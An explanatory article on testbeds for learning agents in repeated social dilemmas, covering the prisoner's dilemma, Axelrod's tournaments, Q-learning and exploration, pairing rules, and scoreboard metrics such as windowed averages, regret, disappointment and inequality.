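# Testbeds for learning agents in repeated social dilemmas: showing scores and strategies over time

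## Repeated social dilemmas and the classic computer tournaments

A testbed for learning agents in repeated social dilemmas is a simulation platform on which many programs repeatedly play the same simple game against one another, while observers track each program's score and strategy. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. Researchers use such games to study how self-interested players can come to cooperate without enforcement. Today's platforms descend from two computer tournaments held around 1980 by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who described them at length in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Programs in a testbed for learning agents change with experience, unlike the finished programs that Axelrod's entrants submitted, so observers need to see different information.

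### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised around 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

Two players choose at the same moment, and each either cooperates or defects. Axelrod's point values have become the conventional ones. The table gives the points of the player who chooses the row:

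| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Two conditions define the game. The first is T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game is repeated. It means that players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other, because alternating earns each player 5 points over two rounds, while mutual cooperation earns 6.

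A round is one simultaneous choice, a match is a series of rounds between the same two players, and a tournament is a set of matches scored together.

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that a match lasts exactly 200 rounds. Both defect in round 200 because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this, so neither gains by cooperating in round 199, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This argument fails when the players cannot tell which round is the last. Let *w* be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. A player who earns *x* points in every round then expects *x*/(1 − *w*) in total.

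Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates earns R/(1 − *w*). One who always defects earns T once and P ever after, for a total of T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). One who alternates, starting with defection, earns T and S in turn, for a total of (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²). At *w* = 0.9, these totals are 30, 14 and about 26 points. Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when *w* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), here 1/2, and at least as well as alternating when *w* is at least (T − R)/(R − S), here 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither always defecting nor alternating beats always cooperating against Tit for Tat, no other plan does.

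The proof shows that cooperation is a sound reply to Tit for Tat, but not that Tit for Tat is the best strategy. Axelrod also showed that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough. For example, a player does best by defecting against an opponent who always defects, but by never defecting against one who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good.

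### Four simple strategies, and three sorts of agent

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next move from what it has seen so far. Besides Tit for Tat, three strategies come up constantly:

- Always cooperate cooperates in every round.
- Always defect defects in every round.
- Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) still lists all four among the most popular strategies for the game. A small tournament between them shows how much depends on the company. Each strategy plays 200 rounds against each of the others and against its own copy, and win-stay-lose-shift opens with cooperation:

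| Points earned by | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs Tit for Tat | vs win-stay-lose-shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Always defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 600 | 2,004 |
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,999 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 600 | 100 | 600 | 600 | 1,900 |

The always-defect strategy wins by five points because it scores 1,000 points against always-cooperate. Without always-cooperate in the tournament, Tit for Tat leads with 1,399 points and always-defect drops to last with 1,004.

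All four are fixed agents, meaning that a person wrote the strategy and it does not change. A trained agent's strategy also stays the same during play, but an optimisation procedure found it beforehand. One such procedure is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate strategies, varies them at random and selects again. A learning agent changes its strategy during the run in response to its results.

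An agent can react to its opponent without learning. Tit for Tat reacts to every move, but its rule never changes. Downing, an entry in Axelrod's first tournament, is harder to classify. It kept running estimates of how often the opponent cooperated after Downing had cooperated and after Downing had defected, and chose whatever would earn the most points in the long run according to those estimates. Its behaviour could shift considerably within a match. But its method for turning a history into a move never changed, and its estimates started afresh with each opponent, so Downing counts as a fixed agent with a long memory. The distinction between fixed and learning agents is partly a convention, since any learning algorithm can be described as a single enormous fixed rule. In a tournament of many matches, the practical test is whether anything an agent learns in one match affects its play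 in the next.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first tournament as a primer on how to play the repeated game well. Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory. Axelrod added a program called RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. In a round robin, each program played every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM. Each match lasted exactly 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to make the average scores more stable, for a total of 120,000 rounds.

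Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winning program, Tit for Tat, which was also the simplest entry. It averaged 504 points per match, where unbroken mutual cooperation earns 600 and unbroken mutual defection earns 200. Backward induction from a known last round predicts scores near 200, but the leading programs scored far higher because they mostly cooperated until the last few rounds.

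Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, though for this tournament he allowed first defections in the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points each when they played one another, and there were enough of them for these games to raise all their averages.

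The move-by-move record of a single match shows how the other programs lost points, which the final scores alone could not explain. Joss played Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10 percent of the time after the opponent cooperated. In the match that Axelrod printed, Joss and Tit for Tat cooperated for five rounds, and then Joss defected at random. Tit for Tat copied the defection in the next round, Joss copied it in the round after that, and the two programs kept taking turns defecting. In round 25 Joss defected at random again, on a turn when it would otherwise have cooperated, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and Tit for Tat with 236, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned each of them 600.

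Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries. All the entrants had received the analysis of the first tournament, and many were computer hobbyists. Adding RANDOM made 63 programs, so later authors often refer to 63 entries. The payoffs and the round-robin format stayed the same. So that programs would not know which round was the last, Axelrod announced that a match would end after any given round with probability 0.00346 (a continuation probability of 0.99654), which gives a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, he drew five lengths before play began (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. They average 151 rounds, so unbroken cooperation earned each player an average of 453 points per match.

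Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again in the second tournament, and it won again, averaging 434.73 points to the runner-up's 433.88. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. A more forgiving rule, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament with an average of 532 points, but it came 24th when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament from the surviving code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, and Tit for Tat again came first.

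Axelrod credited the winner's success to four traits. It is nice. It retaliates at once when the other player defects. It forgives, returning to cooperation as soon as the other player does. And it is clear, so that opponents can recognise it and adapt to it. The book's advice to players adds that they should not envy the other side's score and should not be too clever. Tit for Tat is as unenvious as a strategy can be, since it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, counted its individual victories in the first tournament and found none. (Amnon Rapoport, the lead author, had co-written a rival entry and is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.)

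The evidence for these traits is uneven. It is good for niceness, which had a correlation of 0.58 with score across the whole field in the second tournament. The case for simplicity rests largely on the winner, because short programs did no better on average than long ones in either tournament.

### From a final table to a history

Axelrod's tournaments mainly produced a table of average scores, which is nearly all one needs when the programs are fixed. The programs carried nothing over from one match to the next, so the order of the matches made no difference. One program's average score against another was stable, and more matches gave a better estimate of it.

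Axelrod did take a step towards showing change over time. Using the scores from the second tournament, he simulated a thousand generations in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its success. Tit for Tat led throughout. Harrington, which had placed eighth and was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, gained ground for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs, then died out after they did. A reader could not have foreseen this from the original table. However, only the mixture of programs changed in the simulation, while each program's strategy stayed the same.

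When agents learn, a table of final scores can be misleading. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 agents whose strategies consisted of two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and the probability after the other player defects. At every step, each agent adjusted both numbers in the direction that most raised its average payoff against the whole population. When all agents took steps of the same relative size, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When some agents learned faster than others but the average rate was the same, the population ended up playing a generous form of Tit for Tat that forgives about half of all defections, with payoffs close to the best possible.

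Both populations had gone through a phase in which hardly any agent forgave a defection. What happened next depended on how many agents still returned cooperation, and slow learners kept that number up. A table of final results for each population would have shown the opposite outcomes, but not how they came about.

Some learning agents never reach a final state that a table could report. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of agents that use Q-learning. Each agent estimates the long-run value of each move in each situation, usually picks the move with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other. Because these agents never stopped experimenting, they kept moving between always defect, win-stay-lose-shift and other strategies. Their combination of strategies in the last round therefore depends on when the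 program is stopped, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time that a pair spent in each combination.

A transparent testbed for learning agents therefore has to add a visible history of scores to Axelrod's design, so that observers can tell an agent that scores steadily from one whose score rose and then collapsed. It also needs a visible history of strategies, because similar scores can come from very different strategies. In the small tournament above, always defect and Tit for Tat finish only five points apart. Fixed, documented baseline strategies should play throughout the run, because when every opponent is changing, a rising score may mean only that the opponents have become easier to exploit. Finally, the testbed needs enough runs to tell real differences from chance. Less than one point per match separated first from second place in Axelrod's second tournament, and learning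 agents add more chance through their starting points and exploration.

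## Setting up the games, the pairing and the learning schedule

Whoever builds such a testbed has to choose the game first, because the game determines what an observer can see in each round.

### Matrix games, public goods and grid worlds

The prisoner's dilemma is a matrix game, meaning that its payoffs fit in a small table and each player has a short list of moves. A 200-round match can be written as two rows of 200 letters, so a reader can find the round in which cooperation broke down. The drawback is that cooperating is a single move, so no agent can do it clumsily, late or partially.

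A public goods game extends the dilemma to many players. In the usual version, each player puts any number of their points into a common pot, and the organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. If four players start with ten points each and the multiplier is 1.6, everyone finishes with 16 points if all give everything and with 10 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player finishes with 22 points and the others with 12 each. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players.

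Behaviour is harder to interpret in a public goods game. Contributions come in degrees, so the experimenter has to decide whether 4 points out of 10 counts as cooperation. A player who gives less to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else. When contributions fall, the cause may be greed or retaliation, and it is impossible to tell which from the moves alone.

In a grid world, agents walk around a board and cooperating takes many steps. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché tested learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, a simple grid world with a red and a blue player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Both do best if each collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take everything. They measured cooperation as the share of coins picked up by the player of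 the same colour.

A single step in the Coin Game reveals little about a player's intentions. A red player walking left may be heading for a red coin or a blue one, and several routes to the same coin may be equally short. One of Clifton and Riché's agents tested whether its partner's moves fitted a cooperative way of learning, and tiny differences between the estimated values of equally short routes could make it wrongly conclude that they didn't. The test therefore had to treat nearly equal values as equal. Learning also takes longer in the Coin Game. Clifton and Riché let exploration decline over 30,000 matches, compared with 3,000 in the prisoner's dilemma.

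Grid worlds exist for other dilemmas, such as Cleanup, which involves a public good, and Harvest, which involves a resource that players can exhaust. The Melting Pot benchmark offers dozens more. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) instead chose games simple enough for a designer to calculate the equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own, accepting more stylised situations in return. A matrix game is the sensible default for a testbed meant to show strategies changing. A grid world is worth the extra effort when the question is whether agents can carry out cooperation as well as choose it.

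### How long a match lasts

In a match with a random ending, the designer sets the continuation probability, which most work on learning calls δ (it is the *w* of the calculations above). Suppose that both players use grim trigger: they cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Against such an opponent, always cooperating and always defecting earn the same totals as they do against Tit for Tat, and after a first defection a player can do no better than to keep defecting. Cooperation therefore holds if

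R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is 0.5, as before. The numerator is what a player gains in the round when it first defects, and the denominator is that gain plus the R − P points it loses in each later round. Waiting to defect does not help, because the player faces the same choice after every round of cooperation. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

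The threshold depends on both the payoffs and the punishment. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used a temptation of 4 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to one third. With a temptation of 5, grim trigger avoids Tit for Tat's stricter requirement of two thirds because alternating between defection and cooperation does not pay against it. But grim trigger works badly with learning agents, because they explore by making random moves and cooperation never recovers from an accidental defection. If two grim-trigger players each choose at random in 1 percent of rounds, and half of those choices are defections, about 63 percent of their 100-round matches will contain an accidental defection.

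Passing the threshold does not make cooperation likely. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every δ, and learning agents have to find their way to the better one. Meylahn and Schäfer derived a stricter condition for their Q-learners by asking when win-stay-lose-shift withstands random disturbances better than always defect does. Without exploration, their condition reduces to

δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

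With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 1.5, which no probability can exceed, so the condition predicts that defection will dominate however much the agents care about the future. Raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to 0.67, or to 0.85 if agents choose at random in a tenth of rounds. The condition is a heuristic, but it classified the simulations well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. A designer who uses Axelrod's payoffs by default may therefore be choosing a game in which defection will dominate.

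In that condition, δ is the discount factor in the agents' learning rule, the weight they put on future payoffs. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats the discount factor and the continuation probability as one number, which is right for a perfectly rational player, but on a platform they are separate settings. A match may continue with probability 0.99, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.2 will still act almost as if each round were the last.

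Some designers fix the length of the match anyway. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used exactly 100 rounds, which they considered long enough for their small neural networks to behave as if the match had no end. This is riskier with language models, which may be able to reason backwards from a known last round. The experiment in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes a useful control. It runs matches with a random ending alongside fixed-length matches of the same expected length, so any difference between the two comes from uncertainty about the ending.

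### Who meets whom, and what they know

Axelrod could run his matches in any order, but when agents learn, the order can affect the results. A learning agent that meets "always defect" first will start its second match with different expectations. A designer can shuffle the order in every cycle, or let every pair play before any agent learns, as Wolfe and Plotkin did in their simulations.

Keeping the same partners favours cooperation because each player can repay what the other did. In the human data from 2022 that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most of the five small open-weight language models they tested did not show this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed, rising from 28 to 50 percent. These models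 are old and small, and in the changing-partner condition they also played against an agent without memory, so the pairing was not the only difference. Still, the human figures show how much the pairing rule can affect cooperation when the payoffs stay the same.

On a network, each agent plays only its neighbours. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, put 2,500 learning agents on a square grid and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated, then chose one move to play against all of them. Cooperation peaked at about three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only when exploring. With twelve, they switched moves in 14 percent of rounds, and cooperation typically lasted a single round before they switched. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, agents with four neighbours cooperated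 most, and the hubs almost never cooperated.

Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since more neighbours mean more situations to learn about. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from another explanation, which is that an agent that must play the same move against all twelve neighbours cannot repay any of them individually, so its situation resembles a public goods game. A testbed could separate the two explanations by letting agents choose a different move for each neighbour.

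Designers also decide what agents know about a partner's past. *SODE* (2026) describes a group of five language-model agents that never learn who their partner is. They see the moves of the current match and anonymous totals of cooperation and defection from earlier matches, so no agent can build a personal reputation. A platform can instead publish every agent's name and record, but *CoopEval* (2026) found reputation much less effective among language models than repeated play with the same partner.

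Agents can also develop their own reputation systems. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), each agent learns both to rate others and to act on the ratings. In a group of ten, the agent analysed in the paper always cooperated with partners rated above −0.3 and always defected against those rated below −0.6. However, cooperation lowered a partner's rating by about 1 and defection raised it, and the agents settled into a steady alternation. A display that labelled this number "reputation" without explaining how it worked would mislead viewers.

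### Q-learning and exploration

Much of the work on simple learning agents uses Q-learning. Write Q(*s*, *a*) for the agent's estimate of the long-run value of move *a* in situation *s*, which may be, for instance, the two players' last moves. After each round the agent updates the estimate for the move that it made:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the payoff, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the value of the best move there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the agent values defecting after mutual cooperation at 20. It defects, earns 5 points and reaches a situation where it values the better move at 15. The experience was worth 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 18.5, which makes it 19.85.

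The table is useful to an observer because it contains the agent's strategy. An agent that remembers one round faces four situations, and the higher-valued move in each gives one of 16 strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer identified strategies this way throughout their runs. They also multiplied each payoff by one minus the discount factor before the update, so the values stay on the same scale as the payoffs and can be read as points per round.

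An agent has to explore, because if it always made the move it valued more highly, it would never find out whether it had misjudged the other one. Under the ε-greedy rule, it chooses at random in a small share ε of rounds. Under the softmax rule, it makes each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the move's estimated value and τ is the temperature. If the two values differ by 0.1, the agent makes the worse move 27 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and about 48 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.

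Many experimenters reduce exploration over time so that the agents' behaviour stabilises. Critics have argued that some of the cooperation in such experiments is a by-product of this reduction. Constant exploration avoids this problem, but a designer then needs another way to decide when a run is long enough. Meylahn and Schäfer started ten runs from different Q-values and checked after 200 million rounds whether the share of time spent in each main strategy agreed across runs to within five percentage points. The shares often differed by more than that when learning and exploration rates were low.

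### When everyone learns at once

Standard single-agent learning methods assume that an action will keep having the same consequences. This assumption fails when the partner is also learning, because the partner's behavior changes.

A Q-learner can cooperate with a partner that always defects because its value estimates are out of date. For example, a Q-learner without memory has one value for cooperating and one for defecting. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, against a partner that always cooperates, the value of defecting settles at 50 and that of cooperating at 48. If the partner then starts to defect in every round, the correct values drop to 10 and 9, although the payoff table is the same. The agent keeps defecting, and its estimate for that move falls by a little under half a point per round. After six rounds the estimate is below 48, the outdated value of cooperating, so the agent cooperates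 in the seventh round and in nearly half of the rounds for some time afterward. An observer who saw only the moves might take this for forgiveness. If the partner is also learning, the misplaced cooperation rewards its defection, and the correct values change again.

How fast each agent learns therefore affects the others. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, differences in learning rates led the population to cooperate, but only when they were present early in the run. If rates differed until forgiveness collapsed, the population still reached cooperation after all agents were switched to the same low rate. Introducing different rates at that point did not produce cooperation in a population that had learned uniformly until then. A designer who changes learning rates during a run should record when they change and by how much.

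In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied learning rates by placing 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to produce a resource that all agents consume, and all agents suffer from crowding. The agents use Q-learning only to decide whether to stay, move left or move right. Because cooperators always remain cooperators, the experiment yields no cooperation rate, and the results cover only where the agents gather and their total payoff.

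The learning agents earned less than agents that moved at random, whose total welfare was 2,199. Welfare was 1,977 when cooperators and defectors both learned at a rate of 0.05, and 1,599 when defectors learned four times more slowly than cooperators. Average welfare was below the random level at every tested combination of rates in which cooperators learned. The cooperators learned to move to richer patches and crowded together there. Total production does not depend on where they stand, so they lost far more from crowding than they gained. When Zhang and Zhao penalized agents during training for the crowding they caused others, welfare under equal learning rates rose from 1,977 to 2,203.

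The length of training changed which condition produced higher welfare. After 200 training episodes, welfare was higher when both cooperators and defectors learned than when only cooperators did (1,977 against 1,759). Near the end of 1,600 episodes it was lower (1,587 against 1,731), although these longer runs used only three seeds per condition. Training partners mattered even more. Cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors produced a welfare of 1,759 alongside them, but only 883 when the experimenters replaced those defectors with trained ones. A learned strategy is fitted to the agents it trained with, so a testbed should record those agents along with the score.

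### One policy or many, and learning on or off

Designers often save computing time by giving all agents the same policy, which turns what an agent observes into a move. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this affects cooperation. Their 900 agents stood on a 30-by-30 grid, each playing one move per step against its four neighbours. A single neural network estimated every agent's Q-values from five bits, which recorded the last moves of the agent and its four neighbours. The network was trained on the pooled experience of all 900 agents.

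Each run had 95,000 training steps, during which the softmax temperature gradually fell, followed by 5,000 evaluation steps with learning disabled. Weng and Lee repeated every setting with 30 seeds. Cooperation declined steadily as exploration increased and as the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. In a moderate dilemma (T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.25), cooperation stayed relatively high when the temperature averaged 0.2 or less over the first half of training, and fell at higher averages. The type of network made little difference, except that cooperation was low at every level of exploration on small-world networks, which include some long-distance links.

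Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the shared policy, which receives conflicting signals from agents in different surroundings. Their test of this explanation gave mixed support. When they divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own neural network, the decline levelled off and partly reversed at high exploration. But cooperation was so much lower overall that they had to reduce their cutoff for "sustained cooperation" from 55 to 15 percent. Telling the agents both the current temperature and the stage of training worked better, and cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. This fits the moving-target problem, because four cooperating neighbours can mean something different early in training than late.

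Learning was off during evaluation, but the temperature stayed at 0.1, so the agents still chose partly at random. The gap between the values of cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero as exploration in training increased, and an agent with no gap chooses each move with equal probability. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect indifference between the moves rather than a learned preference for defecting.

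Sharing a policy also changes what a scoreboard means, because a table of these 900 agents would show one learner in 900 positions. However, five bits allow only 32 situations, so a platform could print the whole shared strategy on one page. Separate policies make the agents real competitors, but then there are 900 strategies to display.

Whether to evaluate with learning on or off depends on what the score should measure. Clifton and Riché distinguish the base game, in which agents choose moves, from the learning game, in which the people behind the agents choose learning algorithms and receive the resulting payoffs. Freezing the agents measures how well they play the base game at one moment. This is clean and repeatable, but agents that never settle may score differently if frozen a little later. A score that accumulates while the agents learn measures the algorithm, including the payoffs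 lost to mistakes during learning. A testbed for comparing learning agents needs this running score, with frozen evaluations at regular intervals to show what each agent has learned so far.

### Learning within a match and through the prompt

A Q-learner adapts by changing its stored values. An agent whose policy takes the match history as input can also adapt within a match without changing anything stored. Weis and colleagues combined the two methods by giving their agents' neural networks all the previous rounds of a match as input and training the networks between matches. Half of an agent's matches were against another learning agent, and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. They did not tell the agent which kind of opponent it faced.

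The agents learned to identify their opponent from its early moves and then play the best reply. An opponent can exploit this adaptability by steering an agent into accepting an unfair share. When two agents that had learned to do this met, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthened the cooperation. Across ten seeds, agents that trained in the mixed field ended up cooperating. They ended in mutual defection if Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies. They also did so if each agent knew from the start what it was facing, including the full strategy of any fixed opponent, because the agents then no longer needed to adapt during a match.

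A language model in a testbed usually adapts only through the text in its prompt. Before each round with a fixed partner, Gao and Raffo gave the model the payoffs and a list of all earlier rounds, with both players' choices and the points earned. The model replied with one letter. Its weights never changed, so the list was its only memory. If a platform clears the list after each match, the language model is a fixed agent, just as Downing was in Axelrod's tournament. If the platform carries the list, or the model's own notes, into the next match, the model becomes a learning agent. The designer controls how this agent learns by choosing what to copy into the prompt and what to cut when the history grows too long. Observers need to see the prompt to tell whether a change in play came from the opponent or from cuts to the history.

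### What Coopetition-Gym lets a designer configure

Pant and Yu's Coopetition-Gym puts many of these choices into one software package. Its twenty games have two to six agents and last 40 to 200 steps in the standard experiments. They include a repeated dilemma with trust, team production, a public goods game with punishment, and models of real business relationships such as Samsung and Sony's joint venture in LCD screens. In every game a move is a number between zero and the agent's endowment, so agents can cooperate partially. The designer can have agents move simultaneously or in turn. Moving in turn changes the game because the second player sees the first player's move.

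The package's most distinctive setting is the reward that agents learn from, which is separate from the payoff that the game produces and has three versions. A private reward is the agent's own payoff, and a cooperative reward is the group's average payoff. An integrated reward is the agent's own payoff plus a weighted sum of the other agents' payoffs, where each weight is between 0 and 1 and expresses how much the agent depends on that partner. If two agents earn 10 and 4 points and the first puts a weight of 0.5 on the second, the first agent's reward is 10 if private, 7 if cooperative and 12 if integrated.

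Rewarding agents for each other's points can remove the dilemma. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if each player adds *d* times the other's points to their own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3*d* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is at least as good once *d* reaches two thirds. Against a defector, a weight of one quarter is enough. Agents with weights above two thirds may look like skilled cooperators when they are only following their rewards. A platform that uses such rewards in training should still report the original payoffs and publish the weights.

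By default, each agent sees the weights that it places on the others. A designer can hide them by setting `interdependence_visible` to false, so that agents must infer from experience how closely their interests are tied. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on the package's games, with seven seeds per setting, but always left the weights visible. Their results therefore don't show whether agents cooperate less when the weights are hidden.

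## What the scoreboard should count

The obvious number to put on a scoreboard is each agent's cumulative score, the sum of its payoffs so far in the run. Anyone can check it against the moves. But two agents can reach the same total by playing very differently, and the same strategy can come first or last depending on who else is playing.

### What a total leaves out

A table of total points doesn't show whether an agent is improving. Suppose a learning agent is stuck in mutual defection for 500 rounds, earning 1 point a round, and then earns 3 points a round for the next 500. Another agent earns 2 points in every round. After 1,000 rounds both have 2,000 points, so the table shows a tie, although the learner is now gaining a point on its rival every round. The table showed the steady agent ahead through round 999, even though the learner had been earning more per round since round 501.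 A third agent that earned 3 points a round for 500 rounds and then dropped to 1 would also have 2,000.

The other problem is that an agent's score depends on which opponents are in the field. Suppose four agents play ten-round matches, each against the other three. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. When Tit for Tat meets an agent that always defects, it loses the first round and then defects too, so it earns 9 points to the defector's 14. Two defectors earn 10 each. In a field of three Tit for Tat players and one defector, each Tit for Tat player scores 30 + 30 + 9 = 69 and the defector scores 42. If the field instead has one Tit for Tat player and three defectors, Tit for Tat scores 27 and each defector scores 34.

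Each agent follows the same rule in both fields, yet the ranking reverses. Tit for Tat needs a partner that will cooperate with it. Two Tit for Tat players among eleven defectors would still finish ahead, by 129 points to 128, while a single one finishes last however many defectors it meets.

Totals also favour agents that have played longer. Dividing by the number of rounds played solves this for an agent that joins late, but doesn't solve the other two problems.

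### Recent averages and regret

To show current form, a platform can average the payoffs of the last *m* rounds. If *r*(*t*) is the payoff in round *t*, the windowed average is

A(*t*) = [*r*(*t* − *m* + 1) + … + *r*(*t*)] / *m*.

With a window of 100 rounds, the example learner's average score is 1 until round 500, 2 at round 550 and 3 from round 600. A shorter window would react faster but fluctuate more. If payoffs varied independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 2, a 25-round average would typically be off by 0.4 points and a 400-round average by 0.1. The real error is usually larger, because one defection tends to set off others. The window should also cover a full cycle of opponents, because otherwise the line rises whenever the agent meets an easy one.

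A windowed average tells an observer how much an agent earns, but not how much it could have earned. Regret is the usual measure of that gap. It compares the agent's payoffs with those of the best single move, played in every round against the moves that the opponent actually made:

Regret = maxₐ Σ *r*(*a*, *o*ₜ) − Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's move in round *t*, *o*ₜ is the opponent's, and the sums run over all rounds.

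In repeated dilemmas, regret can favor the agent that scores less. Over ten rounds against Tit for Tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points, and its opponent also cooperates ten times. Defecting against those ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so the agent's regret is 20. An agent that always defects earns only 14. Its opponent cooperates once and defects nine times, and no fixed move would have earned more against those moves, so its regret is zero. The calculation assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the agent did, but Tit for Tat copies the agent's previous move.

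Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, proposed a measure without this assumption. "Disappointment" is how much more the agent's best option would have earned than the agent did, if the opponent had been free to respond to that option. It is nearly the same as policy regret, but the options can include complex strategies as well as single moves. In the example, if the options are always cooperating and always defecting, the cooperator's disappointment is zero and the defector's is 30 − 14 = 16. Against a given opponent, lower disappointment always means a higher payoff. This is not true of regret. When Crandall paired six learning algorithms with one particular learning opponent, the algorithms with higher regret earned substantially more.

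No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown opponent. One opponent might punish an opening defection forever, and another might punish an opening cooperation forever, so any first move is a mistake against one of them. An agent also can't calculate its disappointment while it plays, because it can't replay the match. The testbed's operator can calculate it by running the opponent's program again. This is easy with a fixed baseline strategy, but with a learning opponent, the operator first has to restore the opponent to its state before the match.

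Ordinary regret is still useful. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) ran eleven algorithms on 600 two-player games of many kinds and found that low regret generally went with high reward. The exception among their types of game was the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the one with the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each seller does best by slightly undercutting the other, until both reach the lowest possible price. In this game, higher regret went with higher reward for all algorithms but one. A platform that publishes regret for a social dilemma should therefore publish disappointment beside it, at least for matches against baseline strategies.

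### Cooperation, welfare and inequality

An agent's cooperation rate is the number of its cooperative moves divided by the number of all its moves. Group welfare can be the average payoff per agent per round:

W = Σ Rᵢ / (N × T)

Rᵢ is agent *i*'s total, N the number of agents and T the number of rounds that each has played. For inequality, most researchers use the Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and scales the sum by the total:

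G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

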